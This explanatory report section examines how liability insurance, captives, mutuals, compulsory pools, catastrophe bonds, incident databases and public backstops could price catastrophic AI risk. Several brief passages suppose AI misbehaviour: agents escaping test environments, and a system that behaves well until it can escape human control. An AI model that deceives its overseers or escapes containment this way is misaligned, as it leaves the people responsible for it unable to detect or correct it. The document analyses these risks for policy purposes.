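The largest harms exceed what any company could pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that an AI system might help someone release a worse virus. Suppose a developer has a 0.01% chance a year of causing $16 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1.6 billion a year. But the developer's insurer would pay at most $500 million, so the risk adds only $50,000 a year to the expected payout. If expected payouts make up half the premium, the $40 million premium rises by $100,000, or 0.25%.

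Weil's view in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could be compensated. If Weil is right, even a perfectly calculated premium leaves out most of the danger. People who think such catastrophes are practically impossible will disagree, and the less likely the catastrophes are, the less the premium leaves out.

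Human extinction wouldn't lead to a payout, because nobody would be left to sue. A lesser catastrophe could have the same effect if the courts stopped working. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) treats this as an extreme form of the judgment-proof problem, since a court could hold few people, if any, to account afterwards.

Other harms leave many survivors but nobody with an obvious claim. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, doubts that anyone could sue over AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere with an election. Schwarcz and Wolff give mass job losses as another example. A developer's link to the harm can also be too indirect to support a claim. If one developer publishes details that help its competitors catch up, and a competitor then rushes out a dangerous model, the victims have no realistic claim against the first developer.

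Weil proposes using punitive damages to bring some catastrophic risk into ordinary lawsuits. A developer whose system did limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe would pay for the risk it had taken as well as for the harm. This works only if such near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If at most $500 million can be collected per case, damages from 1,000 near misses per catastrophe could cover a harm of up to $500 billion, but damages from ten could cover only $5 billion. A $16 trillion harm would require 32,000 near misses. Punitive damages might also deter a developer without affecting its premium, because some states, including California, don't allow insurers to pay them.

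Premiums could still be indirect evidence about catastrophes if the same weaknesses cause both small and large losses. Weil argues that they often do, since better security, containment and monitoring reduce both. Weil's example is a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which safeguards were weak and containment failed. If a developer pays a lot for ordinary cover because its agents keep escaping their test environments, it is probably more likely to have a disaster too.

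But a low premium would be much weaker evidence of safety. Weil also describes an AI system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Until then, it would cause no accidents, so an insurer that priced from its record would charge very little.

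## Rules and institutions that could make insurance prices more reliable

Insurance rules could correct ordinary faults in insurers' prices, such as those caused by low limits, broad exclusions and owners with too little to lose, but no rule would expose an AI system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape. Most proposals copy arrangements from nuclear power, hurricane insurance or aviation.

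### Two kinds of compulsory insurance

Trout compares two laws that would make AI companies carry liability insurance.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and users of AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms | A wide range, including many small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure or biological attacks |
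| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for the named catastrophes |
| Who may sell | Any insurer, including a captive | Only insurers with a high rating, such as an A from AM Best, and no captive that serves a single parent |

Trout expects the broad mandate to achieve little. Insurers would separate AI cover from ordinary policies sooner, so more businesses would see a price for AI risk. But insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever they legally could, and the largest AI companies would insure themselves through captives.

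The narrow mandate addresses low coverage limits. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance a year of causing $500 million of harm and a 0.1% chance of causing $10 billion, and would be liable for all of it. Its expected harm is $15 million a year. An insurer with a $100 million limit expects to pay $1.1 million a year, so its price reflects only 7% of the expected harm. With a $2 billion limit, the insurer expects to pay $7 million a year, and its price reflects 47%.

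An insurer facing a possible $2 billion claim also couldn't safely sell a few policies and wait to see what happened. Trout expects it to model the causes of a disaster in advance, and would also have the law require it to look for new threats. The rating rule would keep out insurers too financially weak to pay.

But a developer that has to buy insurance can't walk away from a bad offer, which removes one check on high prices. Trout also thinks insurers probably wouldn't sell this much cover voluntarily, so the narrow mandate depends on creating a new insurer. Most of the business would go to that insurer, which weakens the usual objection to proposals from AIUC's staff.

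### Why a captive's price reveals little

A captive's premium is a payment from one part of a company to another, and CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition". If a developer paid its captive $100 million instead of $10 million for $2 billion of cover, the group's total wealth would be the same, apart from tax, and it would bear the same loss after an accident. The parent can therefore set the premium for tax reasons or to make its models look safe.

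A captive lets its parent avoid an outside insurer's profit margin and ambiguity loading and keep information confidential. Its managers may see test results that no outsider would get, but they work for the company whose risk they are pricing. The captive has no other customers, so a poor financial rating does it little harm. Trout expects a captive to go along with a parent that wants to take more risk than market participants think wise.

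Large developers have the money to insure themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* describes OpenAI considering a form of self-insurance, drawing on roughly $60 billion from investors. If an insurance mandate accepted captives (insurers owned by the companies they cover), smaller competitors would probably have to pay very high premiums or go without cover.

### A mutual or a compulsory pool

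Trout would prefer a mutual insurer owned by the frontier AI developers, modeled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which nuclear operators own. If the developers didn't form one, the government could make insurance companies set up a joint pool, which is how Trout says American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) began.

A mutual could narrow the gap between what developers know and what their insurer knows. Developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear companies do. They would also have a reason to watch each other, because a disaster at one would damage all their reputations. But they compete for the same customers, and might not want to show an unreleased model to an insurer that their rivals partly own.

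Developers that own their insurer through a mutual would also set their own premiums. They might tolerate high premiums better than an ordinary insurer's customers would, because a mutual returns its surplus to its members when claims turn out low.

Suppose five developers each need $2 billion of cover. One has a 3% annual chance of a full claim and the other four have a 1% chance each, so expected claims are $140 million a year. If they split this equally, each pays $28 million. If they pay according to risk, the riskiest developer pays $60 million and the others pay $20 million each. Four of the five would vote for premiums based on risk, so the members have good reason to get the differences between their premiums right.

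Members of an AI mutual would have less reason than NEIL's members to collect enough in total premiums. NEIL mainly covers its members' own losses, such as damage to their reactors, while an AI mutual would mostly pay outsiders. If the AI mutual collected only $70 million a year, it would have $700 million after ten years without a claim, before investment income. A $2 billion claim would then exceed its funds by $1.3 billion. The developer that caused the accident would still owe the rest, but if the accident bankrupted it, the victims would bear much of the shortfall.

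The mutual could instead bill its members after an accident. American nuclear operators already share the cost of a large accident this way. Each of the five developers would pay $400 million towards a $2 billion claim, which would give them all a strong reason to insist on safety. But they would pay no premium for that cover in advance, so outsiders would have no price to learn from.

Insurance companies would own a compulsory pool. Because they would bear its losses and wouldn't profit from the AI models, they would have little reason to undercharge. They might overcharge, because developers would have to buy the insurance. Trout expects a pool to charge substantially more than a mutual and to do somewhat less to prevent accidents, though ANI's inspections show that a pool can examine its clients closely.

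An outsider should therefore suspect that a mutual's prices are too low and a pool's are too high. Either would probably be the only seller, which would end the winner's curse but leave no rival's price to compare with its own.

### Making liability follow the harm

None of these insurers would charge for harms that never lead to a claim. Trout and colleagues suggest strict liability for certain catastrophes, which would make a developer pay even if it was careful. In the earlier comparison, developers A and B each paid $40 million for a $500 million limit, although A was four times as dangerous. If every such harm led to a full payout, A would pay $200 million and B $50 million.

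The law could also make the rest of the industry pay what a bankrupt developer can't, or allow victims to sue only one designated company. Limiting lawsuits to one company would make the risk easier to insure, because insurers could put their capital behind a single policy. But other companies would have less reason to be careful unless the designated company could recover money from them.

Trout offers workers' compensation as a precedent. After American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers employed inspectors and engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery also improved over that period, so insurers probably caused only part of the decline.

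OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed an Illinois bill that would shield AI developers from liability for disasters if they published safety plans and hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. Such a law would lower insurance premiums even though it wouldn't make any model safer.

### Catastrophe bonds

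Investors can also insure a developer directly. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes adapting the catastrophe bonds that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, and so could gain from such a market.

Investors would buy a bond from a separate legal entity, which would keep their money in safe assets. The developer would pay investors a yearly coupon, much like a premium. If a defined catastrophe happened, the entity would use some or all of the money to pay for the harm. If it didn't, investors would get their money back when the bond ended.

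Bond investors put up the full amount in advance, which removes the insurer's default risk. It also means they can't pass the loss to anyone else, as the owners of a thinly capitalised insurer can. Fund managers may still take too much risk with other people's money if they earn their fees every year.

The coupon would be the expected loss plus a multiple of that loss to compensate investors for the risk. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, together they could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover. Trout thinks insurers might sell at least that much and expects them to charge less, between 6% and 10%. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

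Someone who saw a 12% coupon would have to guess the multiple to work out the expected loss, which would be 2% if the multiple were 5 and 4% if it were 2. The multiple also depends on how much money investors have available. Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Fermat Calls Surge in Cat-Bond Sales Breathtaking* reports that catastrophe bonds paid about 11 percentage points more than US government debt in early 2023, but only 6.5 three years later, after new investors had arrived. That is a fall of about 40%, though hurricanes had not become 40% less likely. AI bonds might need to pay extra, because an AI disaster would probably lower the price of technology shares at the same time.

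The definition of the catastrophe matters just as much. Reti and Weil describe three kinds of trigger:

- **A court award** is accurate, but investors and victims could wait years for it.
- **A measured event**, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above some threshold, allows quick payment but may not match the harm.
- **Total losses across the industry** avoid arguments over which developer was responsible, but weaken each developer's incentive to be careful.

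A developer could lower the coupon on its bond by proposing a narrow trigger. If the trigger covered only half of the catastrophes the developer might cause, a 2% expected loss would mean at least a 4% chance of catastrophe. A reader commenting on the article asked what would happen if someone used AI to obtain a biological weapon and then set it off. The bond's terms would have to specify what happens in that case before investors could price the bond.

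Investors would also need somebody to estimate the probability. Reti and Weil propose a Catastrophic Risk Index, built from the work of evaluators such as METR, that would raise or lower each developer's coupon. They would require developers to publish risk measures and accept audits. But if most investors relied on the same index, the coupon would mainly reflect the index's estimate plus a margin. METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that developers would keep some of the most useful evidence private.

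Trout and colleagues accept that bonds might bring scattered private information into a price, but doubt that they can replace standards, underwriting and audits. They say such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Evans (2026) reported in September, in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, that the main catastrophe bond market hadn't produced a new cyber bond that year. In Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks*, the lawyer Brad Adderley recalls working in 2025 on four or five vehicles that would let investors share insurers' liability risks. Only two reached the market, which he blames partly on uncertainty about extreme losses.

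Some bonds with "AI" in the description wouldn't cover AI's behaviour. *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* (Singh) describes data-centre bonds that could each provide up to $1 billion of cover, but mainly against earthquakes and hurricanes.

### Shared data and clearer policies

Pooling incident records would help with both scarce data and the winner's curse. Suppose five insurers have each seen 20 claims from similar groups of clients. Chance alone would give each insurer's estimate of the claim rate a standard deviation of about 22%, and the lowest of the five estimates would be about 26% too low on average. If the insurers pooled their 100 claims, they would share one estimate with a standard deviation of 10%, and an insurer would no longer win business because its own clients happened to have fewer claims.

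Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project as a successful example of pooling data. It used pooled malpractice records to improve medical practice and helped reduce deaths. For AI, they want insurers to build a shared database and NIST, the US standards institute, to run an anonymous one. They would also require companies to disclose severe incidents.

NIST's database would copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. CSIS explains that pilots and controllers send that system tens of thousands of reports a year because it removes their names and gives them some protection from penalties. CSIS thinks AI incidents are safer to share than software weaknesses, since an attacker can't use a report that a chatbot invented a medical code. That is true of simple errors, but a report explaining how an agent escaped its test environment could be very useful to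 an attacker.

Even Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will make AI safer, want regulators to collect standard incident data. The data would help most with common losses. However, records of older models would soon lose their value, and insurers would also need data on how much AI systems are used.

Regulators could also deal with silent cover by making insurers state whether each policy covers AI. In July 2019 Lloyd's ordered its insurers to do this for cyber losses, and phased the rule in from January 2020. CSIS and Trout et al. recommend something similar for AI. Such a rule would probably lead to more exclusions at first, but businesses would know when they lacked cover, and insurers that kept the cover would have to consider charging for it.

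### Public backstops

Insurers sometimes charge too little, but fear of an enormous shared loss can also make them charge far more than the expected loss or refuse to sell. A government can address that fear by promising to pay losses above a certain size, which caps what insurers could owe.

American nuclear law covers accident losses in layers. Private insurers pay first, then the nuclear operators collectively, with the government as a backstop. Trout and colleagues sketch a similar structure for AI. By CSIS's reading, private insurers would cover about $500 million and an industry fund would cover a sum in the low tens of billions. Trout and colleagues prefer this structure to the US terrorism programme, which they describe as a straight subsidy, and they cite evidence that the programme has made policyholders less careful.

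Suppose a shared model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 billion loss. Insurers cover the first $1 billion, and the government covers the other $4 billion without charging for it. The expected loss is $50 million a year, but insurers expect to pay only $10 million of it, so their premiums would reflect a fifth of the expected loss. A safety measure that cost $15 million a year and halved the chance of an accident would reduce the total expected loss by $25 million a year. It would save insurers only $5 million a year, so they wouldn't pay for it.

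The government could charge $40 million for its share. This charge would put the missing risk back into the price, but it would encourage safety only if it fell when a developer became safer. Officials would then face the same pricing problem as insurers. Trout suggests that prediction markets might eventually help, and Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could pass on summary scores from classified safety tests.

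CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but collect incident data before activating it. It argues that a backstop would cost nothing if it never had to pay. That is true for the Treasury, but cheap protection could still encourage companies to take more risk. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* asks why the public should underwrite a private technology at all when, unlike vaccines, it doesn't clearly provide a public good.

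CSIS also warns that nuclear reactors are a poor model for deciding when the government should pay, because there are few of them, their locations are known, and a single regulator oversees them. Merck's dispute with its property insurers over the NotPetya cyberattack lasted until 2024, partly because they disagreed about whether an exclusion for acts of war applied. A government backstop that doesn't precisely define an AI catastrophe could lead to similar delays.

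### Objections to compulsory insurance

Some critics worry that compulsory insurance would replace direct regulation. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance and compensation funds assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. To guard against a catastrophe that nobody could pay for, it proposes licensing, testing before release and legal power to stop a developer. Trout agrees that insurance could crowd out public expertise, but replies that the two can also support each other. Car insurers, for example, promoted airbags and then lobbied the government to require them. Trout's reply is more convincing for ordinary accidents than for extinction, which no premium can cover. A legislature could require both insurance and a licence.

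A mandate could also keep smaller firms out of the market. If the annual premium were 8% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $160 million a year, about a third of the revenue of a developer with $500 million in sales. Trout would apply the narrow mandate only to the few developers at the frontier, and suggests that any smaller ones the law covered could buy less insurance. But a small developer can release a dangerous model, so with a lower limit the premium would again leave out much of the potential harm.

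If no insurer sold the required cover, the mandate would amount to a ban. Trout would consider it a failure if AI development halted for lack of insurance, and proposes the mutual and the compulsory pool to prevent that. Supporters of a pause in development might object less. Lawmakers would have to get the new insurer running before the requirement took effect.

Insurers might also lobby to limit their clients' liability. Trout points to a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence of insurers' influence. That is mildly reassuring, but the finding may not apply to insurers owned by a handful of very rich AI companies.

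### What governments and companies have adopted

As of December 2026, no legislature appears to have required frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for such a law, modelled on the insurance rules for nuclear power. In mid-October, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had not yet passed any federal AI law. Its account of Anthropic's draft bill mentions testing and independent evaluators but no insurance. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes proposals for audits, shutdown controls and a ban on superintelligence, but no insurance mandate.

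Liability has had more attention. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. The CLAIM Act, a Democratic proposal, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The European Union moved the other way in 2025, when it formally withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive.

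States have gone furthest on reporting and verification. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that makes frontier developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Connecticut will license up to five organisations to verify AI systems in a voluntary pilot from July 2027, and courts will give their findings some weight. CSIS praises this model, but Fathom, the nonprofit that developed it, also funded the CSIS report. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed by June 2026, while modest ones close to existing industry practice had become law. A $2 billion insurance mandate would go much further than the bills that passed.

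China has encouraged AI insurance without making developers buy it. In March 2026 four agencies issued guidelines that call for specialised AI insurance policies and a national risk reserve. The guidelines are meant to speed up the use of AI, so the state might welcome premiums that are too low.

Some technology companies already use captive insurers for other risks. No frontier developer appears to have formed a mutual insurer, and none is known to have sold a catastrophe bond covering harm caused by its models.
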